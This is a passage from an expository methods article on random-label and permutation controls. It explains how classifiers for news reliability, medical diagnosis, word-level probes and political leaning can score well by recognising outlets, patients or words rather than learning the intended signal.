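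The penalty lowered test accuracy on CIFAR-100. Some of the dataset's test pictures are near-copies of training pictures, and memorising helps with those. The penalty did less harm on a version without the near-copies, so the near-copies explain part of the drop.

Becker and colleagues also tried the method on text, with the same type of model that Zhou and colleagues used for news. They trained RoBERTa to classify posts from Yahoo! Answers and attached a head to each of its 12 layers to predict the random labels. The heads predicted many of these labels correctly, with the highest accuracy at the seventh layer. RoBERTa can therefore store details of individual texts while it learns true labels. Suppressing this memorisation did not improve its test accuracy.

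### What the two scores mean for news

When each news article has its own random label, training accuracy measures how well a model can memorise articles under the chosen settings. Arpit and colleagues' work with images suggests that a model able to score 100% on random labels need not rely on memorising when it is trained on gold labels. A low score may be due to a small model, a large dataset or too few passes over the data.

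Each article's random label must stay the same throughout training. If a program mistakenly draws new labels on each pass, training accuracy will stay at chance, and the model will wrongly appear unable to memorise.

Test accuracy should be at chance however well the model memorises its training articles. With two equally common labels, about 95% of scores fall between 47% and 53% for 1,000 test articles, and between 49% and 51% for 10,000. The random labels have no connection with content or outlet, so neither can explain a score clearly above this range. The most likely cause is that some texts appear in both the training and test data with the same label. If there are no such texts, the researchers may have made a mistake in assigning the labels.

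One such mistake is to insist that every random label differ from the gold label. Stephenson and colleagues deliberately let some random labels match the true ones by chance, because a rule against matches reveals information about the random label. With ten categories, a model that recognises a cat could rule out "cat" and guess the random label correctly one time in nine instead of one in ten. With only "reliable" and "unreliable", the rule would reverse every gold label, and the model could learn the reversed labels as easily as the originals.

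When each article gets its own random label, a chance-level test score shows that memorising individual articles is not enough to classify new ones. The model may still recognise outlets, because doing so would not help it predict these labels. RoBERTa scored 95% on test articles when Zhou and colleagues assigned random labels by outlet, so it must have used features that an outlet's articles share, or texts that appeared more than once.

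### One draw or several for copied articles

Outlets often copy articles, so researchers who label each article at random have to decide whether all copies of a text share one label or each gets its own.

Suppose that the two labels are equally common and that the model memorises its training data perfectly. If all copies share one label, the model classifies the copied test articles correctly and guesses on the rest. If c is the share of test articles with a copy in the training data, the expected accuracy is

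c + (1 − c)/2 = 1/2 + c/2

If each copy of an article has its own random label, a copy's label in the training data does not help predict another copy's label in the test data. The expected score is therefore 50% however many copies there are, so a chance-level result does not show that the collection is free of copies.

Drawing a label separately for each article limits training accuracy when the training data contains duplicates. Two identical articles will have different labels half the time, but the model must give both the same answer. It can get both right when the labels agree and only one right when they differ, so its best expected accuracy on such pairs is 75%. If a fifth of the training articles belong to identical pairs, the highest expected training accuracy is 95%, and a model that stops there may have memorised everything it could.

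Gold labels fall between these two cases. Copies always share a gold label within an outlet but may not across outlets. Researchers can run both versions on the same articles and compare the test scores to see how much a model can gain from copies when their labels always agree. Repetition can matter with true labels too. In *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, Kirichenko (2026) studied classifiers that separate human from machine-written text in a Russian collection of 1,882 documents, and listed repetition among the features the classifiers detected besides style.

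Sometimes the code determines whether copies of an article share a random label, without anyone noticing. If it assigns a label to each row of a table, each copy gets its own random label. If it looks labels up by headline, copies with the same headline share a label, but so do unrelated articles with the same headline. Outlets may also change the headline of an agency report or cut its last paragraph. To give such edited versions one label, researchers first have to decide how similar two texts must be to count as the same article.

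## Medical records: reshuffling diagnoses patient by patient

Zhou and colleagues reported the result of a single shuffle. Medical researchers had already developed a version of the control that repeats the shuffle at least a thousand times and uses the results in a statistical test.

In these medical datasets, a few dozen people record their voices or movements many times, often with a phone, and a model learns to tell people with a disease from healthy people. Each recording is labelled with the diagnosis of the person who made it, just as a news article is labelled with the rating of its outlet. With a random split, the same people appear in the training and test data, so a model can recognise a person and repeat the diagnosis it learned for them.

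Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) found that almost half of the studies they reviewed in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* used a random split.

### Eight people with two records each

Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues proposed a test for this problem in *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (2017). They explain it with a small example and reuse it in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* (2019). Four patients ("cases") and four healthy people ("controls") each contribute two records. The table shows the first shuffle.

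| Person | True diagnosis | Shuffled diagnosis, both records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Case | Case |
| 2 | Case | Control |
| 3 | Case | Control |
| 4 | Case | Case |
| 5 | Control | Case |
| 6 | Control | Control |
| 7 | Control | Control |
| 8 | Control | Case |

The procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the 16 records at random into training and test data. In the example, each half contains one record from each person.
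2. Shuffle the eight diagnoses among the eight people, and give both of a person's records the new diagnosis.
3. Train a model on the training records with the shuffled diagnoses.
4. Compare the model's output for the test records with the shuffled diagnoses, and note the score.
5. Go back to step 2 and repeat many times, always with the same training and test records.

As with per-outlet random labels, a classifier can still predict the label by recognising the person. It can't do so by detecting the disease, because two of the four patients are now labelled as cases and two as controls, and the healthy people are split the same way.

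Chaibub Neto and colleagues measured performance by AUC, which here is the probability that the model ranks a random "case" record above a random "control" record. Unlike accuracy, AUC has a chance level of 0.5 even when one label is more common. If Zhou and colleagues had used AUC, it would be clear whether chance after their shuffle was 50% or 69%.

### How to read a thousand scores

Repeating the shuffle 1,000 times produces 1,000 scores, which form the permutation null distribution. A permutation is a rearrangement. "Null" refers to the null hypothesis, the assumption being tested, which here is that the model has learned nothing about the disease.

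The distance between this distribution and 0.5 measures how well the model recognises people. If recognising people doesn't help, the scores cluster around 0.5. If their median is 0.9, the model can predict arbitrary diagnoses very well for people it has already seen.

Comparing the score on the true diagnoses with the distribution of scores on shuffled ones tests whether the model detects a disease signal beyond recognising individuals. The p-value is the share of shuffles that score at least as high as the true diagnoses. If 30 of 1,000 do, the p-value is 0.03, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a signal. If the true diagnoses score in the middle of the distribution, the model does no better with them than with shuffled ones.

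The calculation assumes that the diagnoses are exchangeable, meaning that if the disease left no trace in the records, every assignment of the diagnoses to patients would be equally likely.

The median can be slightly above 0.5 even when the model does not recognise individuals. In one of Chaibub Neto and colleagues' simulations, records differed only by diagnosis and random noise, so a model had no way to recognise individual patients, but the median was still 0.55. This is probably because many shuffles do not split the patients with the disease evenly between the two new labels. In the eight-person example, 36 of the 70 possible arrangements do. In the other 34, the disease still partly predicts the shuffled diagnosis, and a model can use that relationship.

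In *Multivariate classification of neuroimaging data with nested subclasses*, Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues (2018) avoided this by allowing only even divisions. They recorded electrical brain activity (EEG) while ten people looked at pictures of faces and ten others looked at pictures of houses. A model identified the type of picture with 82.4% accuracy, where chance was 50%. The researchers then relabelled the people 1,000 times, with each new group containing five who had seen faces and five who had seen houses. Average accuracy across these relabellings was 78.5%. Recognising people was therefore enough for most of the original score, although accuracy with the true labels was still higher than with about 95% of the relabellings.

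As with the news models, the small difference between the two scores does not measure how much the model relied on recognition.

### Voices and finger taps

Chaibub Neto and colleagues applied their test to mPower, a study in which people with and without Parkinson's disease performed short tasks on their phones. They chose 11 men with the disease and 11 without, matched by age. Each man had contributed at least 100 records. They used a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees.

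For voice recordings, the model's AUC was 0.952 with the true diagnoses, and the median was 0.954 with shuffled diagnoses. The model scored at least as high on 58% of the shuffles as on the true diagnoses, so its high score gave no evidence that it had detected Parkinson's disease. The researchers repeated the test with 30 random splits, and the p-value never fell below 0.05.

In the other task, participants tapped on the screen. The model again scored far above 0.5 on shuffled diagnoses, but only 1.4% of the shuffles matched its score on the true ones. It had learned to recognise the participants, but also something about the disease.

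The preprint suggests that voice recordings identify people partly through background noise and the distance between mouth and microphone. Neither is a property of the voice, just as a request for donations is not part of an article's reporting.

The researchers repeated both analyses with larger groups, up to 240 people for voice and 290 for tapping. The scores for shuffled diagnoses fell as the groups grew, because 240 people are harder to tell apart than 22. The people in the largest groups had also contributed fewer records, in some cases only ten, so the model had less data for learning each person's characteristics. The design does not separate these two causes.

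### A perfect score for autism

*Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* (Cavallo, Romeo and colleagues, 2021) used the same test on hand movements. Cameras recorded 20 autistic and 20 non-autistic children as they reached for a bottle to put it in a box, pour from it or hand it to someone. Each child contributed 40 movements. The researchers averaged the model's output over each child's movements and counted how many children it classified correctly.

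With a random split, the model classified every child correctly. A model trained to identify the individual child was also right every time. When the researchers shuffled the diagnoses child by child, every score was above 50%, and the perfect score for the true diagnoses was not significantly higher than the shuffled scores (p = 0.170). Since no score can exceed 100%, this p-value implies that the model also scored 100% in about 17% of the shuffles.

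Cavallo and colleagues conclude that the model trained with a random split did not learn how autistic children's movements differ. The test cannot establish this, because the model often scored 100% with arbitrary diagnoses too, and the true ones could not have produced a higher score. The movements did contain information about diagnosis, since the model classified 75% of the children correctly in a person-disjoint split, where all of a child's movements are in either the training or the test data. This was significantly above chance (p = 0.01). The test can therefore miss a real signal when recognising the child is enough for an almost perfect score.

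The split also matters when researchers choose a model's settings. Cavallo and colleagues tested two versions of the model on children whose data had not been used to develop either one. The version with settings chosen using a person-disjoint split scored 75%, while the one with settings chosen using a random split scored only 58%.

### Diagnosing depression by recognising the patient

A model can also learn to recognise people without receiving any diagnoses. Ugail, Wirt and Howard (2026), in *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features*, used two-second segments of EEG recordings from 33 people with major depression and 30 healthy people. They trained a model only to identify which of the 63 people a segment came from. Converting its output into diagnoses by looking up each person's diagnosis gave an AUC of 1.000.

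A model trained on the real diagnoses had an AUC for single segments of 0.9996 with a random split and 0.939 with a person-disjoint split. The recordings of depressed and healthy people therefore differed in ways that carried over to new people, though depression may not have caused those differences. The study proves that a model can get a perfect score by recognising people, but, like the random-label control on news, it does not prove that the model trained on the real labels did so.

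The random split also made the result look more certain than it was. Over ten repetitions, the standard deviation of the AUC was 0.0004 for the random split and 0.045 for the person-disjoint split.

Separating training and test data by date would not have solved the problem. In another EEG dataset, Ugail and colleagues trained a model on one day's recordings from 15 people and tested it on recordings made 199 days later. It still identified the right person 75% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing.

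### The dispute over splitting by record or by person

Saeb and colleagues recommended person-disjoint splits for any model meant to diagnose new patients. Max Little, who had reviewed their paper, objected in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017). Little, a second reviewer and Saeb's team each wrote separate parts of that joint article.

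In cross-validation, researchers divide the data several times, test on a different part each time and average the scores. The method assumes that the training and test data come from the same distribution. Little objects that a person-disjoint split violates this assumption when each person's records form a distinct cluster. In one set of voice recordings from Parkinson's patients, the distribution of the feature Little examined differed significantly between each patient and the others. Leaving out a patient may then remove an essential part of the pattern that links voice to disease, so that the model fails to learn a pattern it could have learned from the complete data (under-fitting). On this view, the gap between the two splits may arise because the person-disjoint score is too low, and the random-split score may be about right.

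Little also points out that records can cluster by person and still be statistically independent, which removes one of the usual arguments against random splits. Little agrees that recognition can mislead a model, but wants researchers to find and remove its cause. A person-disjoint split would not help, for example, if all the healthy people in a study were younger than the patients.

Saeb and colleagues reply that how to split the data depends on the model's intended use. A diagnostic model has to work on new people, so it should be tested on people who are not in its training data. With a random split and a small group, they write, one could diagnose Parkinson's disease from the length of people's noses. The second reviewer, Gaël Varoquaux, agrees about new patients but adds that a model meant to follow a known patient over time should be trained on that patient's earlier records and tested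 on later ones.

The permutation test answers Little more directly. It uses the same random split for true and shuffled diagnoses, so no person is missing from the training data in either case. Under-fitting caused by missing people therefore cannot explain an AUC of 0.95 on shuffled diagnoses. Chaibub Neto and colleagues concede that under-fitting also occurred in their tapping data. In person-disjoint splits, evidence of a disease signal was weaker and more variable with 22 people, and became much stronger as the number of people grew. They reject only the claim that under-fitting alone explains the gap.

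The autism study supports part of Little's argument. In person-disjoint tests, accuracy was at chance when the model trained on four or ten children, 61% with 20 children and 75% with 39. A person-disjoint score can therefore underestimate how accurate a model could be if trained on more people, but it is still the relevant estimate for using the existing model on new patients.

Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026), in *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, tested whether the gap between scores on random and person-disjoint splits arose because the model was too simple. They used 195 voice recordings from 32 people, a dataset on which Chaibub Neto and colleagues had also found high scores for shuffled diagnoses. A linear model's AUC was 0.892 with random splits and 0.693 with person-disjoint splits when nothing else differed. Under another person-disjoint procedure,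 the linear model scored 0.780, and a random forest, which can learn more complex patterns, scored 0.829 on the same division of people. Datta and Miranda Soberanis conclude that the split inflated the score, not the linear model's simplicity.

This does not settle Little's objection, which is about people missing from the training data, because a more flexible model cannot make up for their absence. The random forest also recovered over 40% of the drop from 0.892 to 0.780, so the linear model's simplicity may have contributed to the drop.

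### From patients to outlets

The same test works for news if outlets replace people and articles replace records. Zhou and colleagues assigned each outlet a random label, which amounts to one shuffle from such a permutation null distribution. One shuffle is enough to show that a model can recognise outlets, but not whether the full-text model's 96.94% on the gold labels is unusually high, because it might have scored 93% or 98% on other shuffles. Even with 1,000 shuffles, the scores might be so close to 100% that the test would miss a real difference between reliable and unreliable outlets, as it did with the autistic children.

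If the gold labels scored significantly higher than the shuffled ones, the cause might still be something other than reliability. Chaibub Neto and colleagues included only men and matched them by age because a model might otherwise have distinguished older people from younger ones. Outlets with the same gold label may likewise share a country, a political leaning or a preference for sports news. Researchers could match reliable and unreliable outlets on such features, but most datasets have too few outlets to match on many features at once.

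The test also requires all of an outlet's articles to have the same label. It therefore does not apply directly to datasets in which fact-checkers labelled each article, because one outlet can have articles with different labels. Chaibub Neto and colleagues mention the same limit for patients whose illness is sometimes mild and sometimes severe.

The number of outlets also affects the scores. In Jamalabadi and colleagues' simulations, arbitrary labels were easier to predict when there were fewer groups, and the Parkinson's results are consistent with this. A high score on random labels is therefore less surprising for ten outlets than for 200. With very few outlets, even the smallest possible p-value may be too large to count as evidence.

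Patients and outlets differ most in how much data each contributes. Every child in the autism study supplied 40 movements, whereas some outlets in Zhou and colleagues' source dataset had thousands of times as many articles as others. Suppose one outlet has 11,000 articles, nine others have 1,000 each, and each of two labels is assigned to five outlets. The large outlet's label will cover 15,000 of the 20,000 articles, so a model that always chooses that label is 75% accurate. AUC keeps the chance level at 0.5, but the large outlet still supplies 11,000 of the 15,000 articles with its label, so the score mainly measures how well the model recognises that one outlet.

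Researchers can take the same number of articles from each outlet, but this discards much of the data. They can also swap labels only between outlets of similar size. This leaves fewer arrangements, and *Multi-level block permutation* notes that restricting the shuffle in this way makes a test less able to detect real effects.

If researchers balance the two labels by discarding articles, they have to rebalance after every shuffle, because which articles they discard depends on the labels. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (Alve, 2026) shows what can happen when researchers don't repeat a label-dependent step. Each simulated study had 40 people, with no real connection between their records and diagnoses, and an analyst picked the best of eight models. Retraining only the chosen model on shuffled diagnoses produced false findings in 24% of the studies, though the test should produce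 them in 5%. Repeating the choice of model after every shuffle reduced the rate to 4%. Both rates are rough because each comes from at most 30 simulated studies.

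## Word-level probes: subtracting the score on random labels

In language model research, a classifier can score well by recognising a familiar word and repeating the label it learned for that word, just as a medical classifier can with a familiar patient. To measure this, researchers give every word a random label, retrain the classifier and subtract the new score from the original one.

A language model such as BERT turns each word of a sentence into a list of numbers that represents the word in that context. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these representations without changing the language model. A typical probe predicts a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. If it is accurate on new sentences, the researchers may conclude that the representations contain information about parts of speech. This does not show that the language model uses that information,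 and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge care in drawing conclusions from its presence alone in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks.

An accurate probe may also have learned the answers itself. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to match the representation of "walk" with the tag "verb" without detecting anything about the word's role in the sentence. Such a probe would mistag "walk" in "a long walk" but make few mistakes overall, because most words have one usual part of speech.

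### One random tag for every word

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how well a probe can memorise. A word type is an entry in the vocabulary, and a word token is one occurrence of it in a text. In their control task, each type gets one random tag, which all its tokens keep in every sentence. They drew the random tags from the real task's 45 tags in proportion to how often each occurs, so that each tag was about as common in both tasks.

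If "walk" is randomly assigned the tag "adjective", it keeps that tag throughout the training and test data. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe has to identify each word from its representation and output the tag it learned for that word. This works only for words in the training data. The highest expected score is therefore the share of test tokens whose word type appeared in training, plus whatever guessing adds on the rest.

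Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the matching random-label task. A probe with high selectivity does well on real tags and badly on random ones, so its success is less likely to come from memorising.

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, using English sentences that people had annotated with grammatical labels. A linear probe computes weighted sums of the numbers in a representation, while a multilayer probe first passes them through one or more hidden layers, which lets it learn more complicated rules. The table gives the results in percent.

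| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, restricted to 10 dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probes were almost equally accurate on real tags, but the large multilayer probes were more than 20 points better than the linear one at memorising random tags. Their extra 0.1 points on the real task may therefore come from their greater capacity rather than from ELMo. Shrinking the single hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points on real tags but by 12.2 points on random ones.

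Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity, which suggests that a probe needs fewer examples to learn parts of speech than to memorise an arbitrary list. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time. It did not raise selectivity here. The probe with one hidden layer scored 4.1 with dropout and 4.5 without it.

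Selectivity can also be negative. In Hewitt and Liang's second task, the probe had to find the word that each word in a sentence depends on grammatically. For the control, each word type got one of three arbitrary rules: choose the word itself, the first word of the sentence or the last. The probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, a selectivity of −0.7.

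In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) found negative selectivity at every stage of a language model's training for two similar tasks, predicting a word's distance from the word it depends on and predicting its depth in the sentence's grammatical structure. They explain that a probe can read a word's identity from the representation more easily than it can read these properties, which depend on the rest of the sentence. Low selectivity can therefore result from the difficulty of the real task as well as the ease of the random one.

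### Outlets in place of words

Hewitt and Liang's design matches the per-outlet control for news almost step by step.

| Part-of-speech probe | News classifier |
|---|---|
| Word type, such as "walk" | Outlet |
| One occurrence of the word | One article |
| Real part of speech | Gold label |
| One random tag for each word type | One random label for each outlet |
| Information that identifies the word | Source cues |

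Both controls give every item in a group the same random label, whereas Zhang and colleagues drew a new label for each picture. The full-text RoBERTa model that Zhou and colleagues trained on news has a selectivity of just under two points.

A word can have different parts of speech in different sentences, so a probe that memorises one tag per word will make some mistakes on the real task. A model that recognises every outlet makes no such mistakes with outlet-level labels, because each outlet has only one label.

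Memorising random labels is also much easier for outlets than for words. A probe has to learn random tags for thousands of words, many of them rare, while a news classifier has to learn labels for at most a few hundred outlets, usually with many articles from each.

### Why count memorising against a probe?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agree that probes need a baseline but object to this one. In the control task, "love" is always a noun or always a verb, so the ambiguity that makes real language difficult has gone. The ideal solution is a lookup table, which returns the tag a word had in training and the most common tag for any unknown word. If u is the share of test tokens with unknown words, and e is the share of tokens that do not have the most common tag, the table's accuracy is roughly

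1 − u × e

If 5% of words are unknown and the most common tag covers 15% of tokens, the table scores 1 − 0.05 × 0.85, or about 96%.

Choosing the probe with the highest selectivity therefore favours one that memorises poorly. Pimentel and colleagues question why this is desirable, since people also have to memorise words to learn a language.

Their broader argument concerns the purpose of probing, which they define as measuring how much a representation reveals about a word's tag. H(T) stands for the uncertainty about the tag T before anyone looks at the representation R, and H(T | R) for the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The information that the representation provides, called mutual information, is the difference:

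I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Researchers cannot calculate H(T | R) directly, but they can train a probe and measure its cross-entropy, which is high when the probe gives the correct tags low probabilities. On average, this cross-entropy cannot be lower than H(T | R), so subtracting it from H(T) gives a lower bound on the mutual information. The bound gets closer to the true value as the probe improves, so deliberately weakening the probe makes the estimate worse. On this view, researchers should use the best probe they can train, and there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and one that finds the information in the representation.

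Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that if every sentence has its own distinct representations, those representations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, because one could in principle reconstruct the sentence from them. A perfect probe would then reveal facts about language but nothing about the language model. Researchers who prefer simple probes may want to know how easily a probe can extract the information, but Pimentel and colleagues offer no measure of this.

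An alternative baseline keeps the real labels and removes information from the input. One probe receives BERT's representations, and another receives vectors from fastText, an older method that gives a word the same vector in every sentence. The difference in how much uncertainty about the label remains shows how much context adds. For English parts of speech, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits. BERT left 0.23 bits and fastText 0.39, so context contributed 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the total. BERT did better than fastText in only five of eleven languages. In theory BERT can never do worse, but real probes are imperfect and have limited training data.

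Memorising is easier to defend for words than for news outlets. Knowing that "walk" is usually a verb is part of knowing English and helps with any new text. Recognising a known outlet adds little to a list of ratings and does not help with new outlets. Whether recognition should count against a news classifier therefore depends on whether its users need to classify new outlets.

To apply the alternative baseline to news, researchers would train one model on the articles and another on only the outlets' names, using the gold labels for both. With outlet-level labels, the name already determines the label. This leaves no uncertainty for the article to reduce, so its measured contribution is zero even if its content is highly informative. The comparison can be useful only when articles from the same outlet have different gold labels.

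### The language model also affects the control score

Hewitt and Liang describe the control task as one that only the probe can learn. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this idea with the 117-million-parameter language model GPT-2. They compared a logistic regression and a multilayer probe with their own method, which turns the task into a question for the language model and trains only a prefix, a series of vectors placed before the text. They repeated the tests on a copy of GPT-2 with its parameters reset to random values. The table gives accuracy in percent.

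| Method | GPT-2, real tags | GPT-2, random tags | Untrained copy, real tags | Untrained copy, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| Multilayer probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Logistic regression | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

Prompting had the lowest selectivity on GPT-2, at 19.80 points, compared with 24.43 for the multilayer probe and 40.81 for logistic regression. This suggests that prompting memorised the most. The results on an untrained copy of GPT-2 suggest that it memorised the least. Prompting scored barely above the 12.58% that a model gets by always choosing the most common tag, while both probes scored much higher.

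Li and colleagues concluded that the control score depends on the representations as well as the probe. The same kind of multilayer probe scored about 24 points higher on random tags with a trained GPT-2 than with an untrained one. GPT-2 had never seen the random tags, but its training had presumably made words easier to tell apart, which the probe needs to memorise each word's tag.

Hewitt and Liang's own results contain the same effect. A linear probe of the same design scored 71.2% on random tags with ELMo's first layer and 65.2% with its second. On real tags the first layer was slightly better, at 97.2% against 96.6%, and a common reading is that it represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang used the difference on random tags to offer another explanation, that the first layer makes words easier to identify and probes take advantage of this. Comparing selectivity across layers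 makes sense when the probe stays the same. The difficulty Li and colleagues found arises when researchers treat selectivity as a property of the probe alone.

For news, the score on per-outlet random labels depends on how distinctive the outlets are, how well the model represents their habits and how much it can memorise. Zhou and colleagues gave the same titles to RoBERTa and to a logistic regression, and RoBERTa scored about eight points higher on random labels. A model that scored lower than both might rely less on source cues when trained on gold labels, or it might be worse at recognising outlets, and perhaps at judging content too. Subtracting the random-label score cannot separate these possibilities. Researchers usually retrain a network such as RoBERTa as a whole, which also leaves no clear boundary between the representation and the probe.

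### Shuffling labels within a group

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) used two controls in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, a study of two language models on 25 sets of reasoning questions. When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, it produces an internal state, again a list of numbers, for each word or piece of a word. The researchers copied each state into a second run in which the same model had to answer immediately. They labelled the state "recovering" if the second run gave the correct answer and "failed" if it did not.

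They trained linear probes to predict this label from the state and tested them on new questions. States from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could take a shortcut by estimating a state's position in the text and predicting the usual success rate there. A news classifier could take a similar shortcut by recognising the outlet.

The origin control gives all states at a position the same random label, whichever question they come from. This corresponds to giving each outlet a random label, and a probe can succeed only by working out the position. The within-position control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. If 30 of 100 states at the fifth position are labelled "recovering", 30 still have that label after the shuffle, but they are a random 30.

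The table gives the average AUC over the 25 tasks, where guessing scores 0.5. Selectivity is the AUC on real labels minus the AUC on the control.

| Language model | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control | Selectivity, origin | Selectivity, within position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 | 0.221 | 0.284 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 | 0.197 | 0.263 |

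The origin control measures how well a probe can identify positions, but this may overstate how useful position is for the real task. Position fully determines the label in the control, whereas in the real data it only shifts the odds, for example from 30% "recovering" at one position to 20% at another. Even a probe that identified every position correctly would therefore often get the real label wrong. The within-position control keeps the real success rates, so its score estimates how well a probe could do using position alone. The scores of 0.552 and 0.532 suggest that position alone helps little.

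The remaining 0.284 and 0.263 come from differences between states at the same position. Some of this may come from the probe recognising questions that the model finds easy, since shuffling labels across questions removes that clue too. Within-position selectivity was positive for all 50 combinations of task and model, but not always convincingly. In the weakest case, Qwen's AUC on a set of questions about causes was only 0.524, and its selectivity reached 0.042 because the control fell below 0.5.

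*Refit the Probe* (2026) preserves the effect of position differently, by swapping whole label sequences between texts. On a task with nested brackets, control accuracy stayed between 24.15% and 24.32%, close to the 24.23% that a probe could get from position alone. With real labels, accuracy was 100%.

A shuffle that ignores groups is less informative. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) shuffled labels example by example for three-class probes, and average accuracy across 13 language models fell to 33.2%, compared with 69% to 91% with real labels. The paper takes this as evidence that the probes depend on meaningful labels. However, a probe that only recognised groups would also fall to chance, as with per-article random labels for news.

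The within-group shuffle works for news only if articles from the same outlet have different gold labels. The table shows this shuffle for two of the four invented newspapers, first with article-level labels and then with outlet-level labels. R again means "reliable" and U means "unreliable".

| Outlet and type of label | Before the shuffle | After the shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| Harbour Courier, individual labels | R, R, U, R, R, R | R, R, R, R, U, R |
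| Evening Lantern, individual labels | U, R, U, U, R, U | R, U, U, U, U, R |
| Harbour Courier, outlet-level label | R, R, R, R, R, R | R, R, R, R, R, R |
| Evening Lantern, outlet-level label | U, U, U, U, U, U | U, U, U, U, U, U |

When articles are labelled individually, the shuffle keeps each outlet's share of reliable articles but breaks the link between an article's content and its label. A model that relies only on which outlet published an article does equally well before and after the shuffle, so a clear drop in accuracy means the model had learned something about individual articles. Researchers should shuffle the labels in the training and test data separately, as Mehrafarin and Konstas did with their subsets of questions, so that each outlet's share stays the same in both.

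When labels are assigned by outlet, every article from an outlet has the same label, so exchanging labels within an outlet reproduces the original dataset. The control therefore repeats the original experiment, and selectivity is zero apart from random variation in training, even for a model that judges every article entirely by its content.

The control can also show little when almost all of an outlet's articles share a label. In Baly and colleagues' AllSides data, for example, only about 3% of articles had a different label from their outlet. Suppose an outlet has 97 articles with one label and three with the other. Shuffling the labels leaves about 94 of the 100 articles with the same label, on average. Always choosing the outlet's usual label gives 97% accuracy on both the real and the shuffled labels, so perfect judgement of content can add only three points on the real ones.

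### Words that the probe has never seen

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, deliberately left out the control task. They trained linear probes on a language model's representation of a word to predict how many times a given letter occurs in it, such as the p's in "apple". No word appeared in both the training and test data. Accuracy was above 80% at most layers of the models they tested.

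They argue that a probe cannot have memorised the answer for a word it has never seen, so there is no memorisation for the control to detect. Random labels for the training words contain no information about the random labels of new words, so the control score would be at chance however well the probe had memorised the training labels.

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues ran the control in such a case. Some of their probes predicted how common a word or sequence of words was, and were tested only on new words or sequences. They measured performance by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average and negative for anything worse. The control scores were all negative, so subtracting them made selectivity higher than the real score. For example, a probe with an R² of 0.60 on real values and −0.10 on random ones would have a selectivity of 0.70, and the extra 0.10 would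 reflect only how badly the probe predicted the random values.

Mehrafarin and Konstas dropped their origin control for a similar reason when they trained a probe on one task and tested it on another. A position's random label in the first task is unrelated to its random label in the second. They kept the within-position control, which scored 0.518 for Llama and 0.507 for Qwen.

New words prevent a probe from looking up a memorised answer, as Datta and colleagues say, but they can still resemble old ones. If "banana" is in the training data and "bananas" is in the test data, a probe may treat them alike and give the correct number of a's without counting. The usual control would not detect this, because it gives the two words separate random labels. Researchers could keep related words on the same side of the train-test split, or give each family of words one random label.

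The equivalent for news is an outlet-disjoint split, where no outlet appears in both the training and test sets. A classifier trained on per-outlet random labels should score at chance on this split, so subtracting its score adds nothing, and researchers can reasonably reserve the control for random splits. Outlets with the same owner raise the same problem as "banana" and "bananas", and putting them on the same side of the split would reduce it.

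## Political leaning: tests for source cues in a trained model

A random-label control trains a new model, so its score doesn't show how a model trained on gold labels makes its predictions. Research on political leaning offers several ways to test the gold-trained model itself. Researchers can test it on outlets that were not in its training data, check whether its internal layers encode the outlet's identity, or add a source cue to an article and see whether the predicted leaning changes.

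### A collapse on unfamiliar outlets

Baly and colleagues report that in a 2019 competition on detecting strongly partisan news, the best systems all did better when they trained only on the small hand-labelled set and ignored the 754,000 articles with outlet-level labels.

In 2020, Baly and colleagues measured how much a leaning classifier depends on familiar outlets. They trained BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text one word at a time, to classify articles as left, center or right. The random and outlet-disjoint splits share the same test articles, from 12 outlets, so neither test is easier. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last two columns show the outlet-disjoint scores after the researchers tried to make the models less dependent on the outlet.

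| Model | Random split | Outlet-disjoint split | Outlet-disjoint, adversarial adaptation | Outlet-disjoint, triplet loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 66.17 | 32.30 | 40.57 | 46.42 |
| BERT | 79.83 | 36.75 | 46.22 | 51.41 |

Always choosing the most common label would score 41.67%. Without special measures, both models scored lower than that on new outlets. BERT's 36.75% is close to the 33.3% expected from picking one of the three labels at random.

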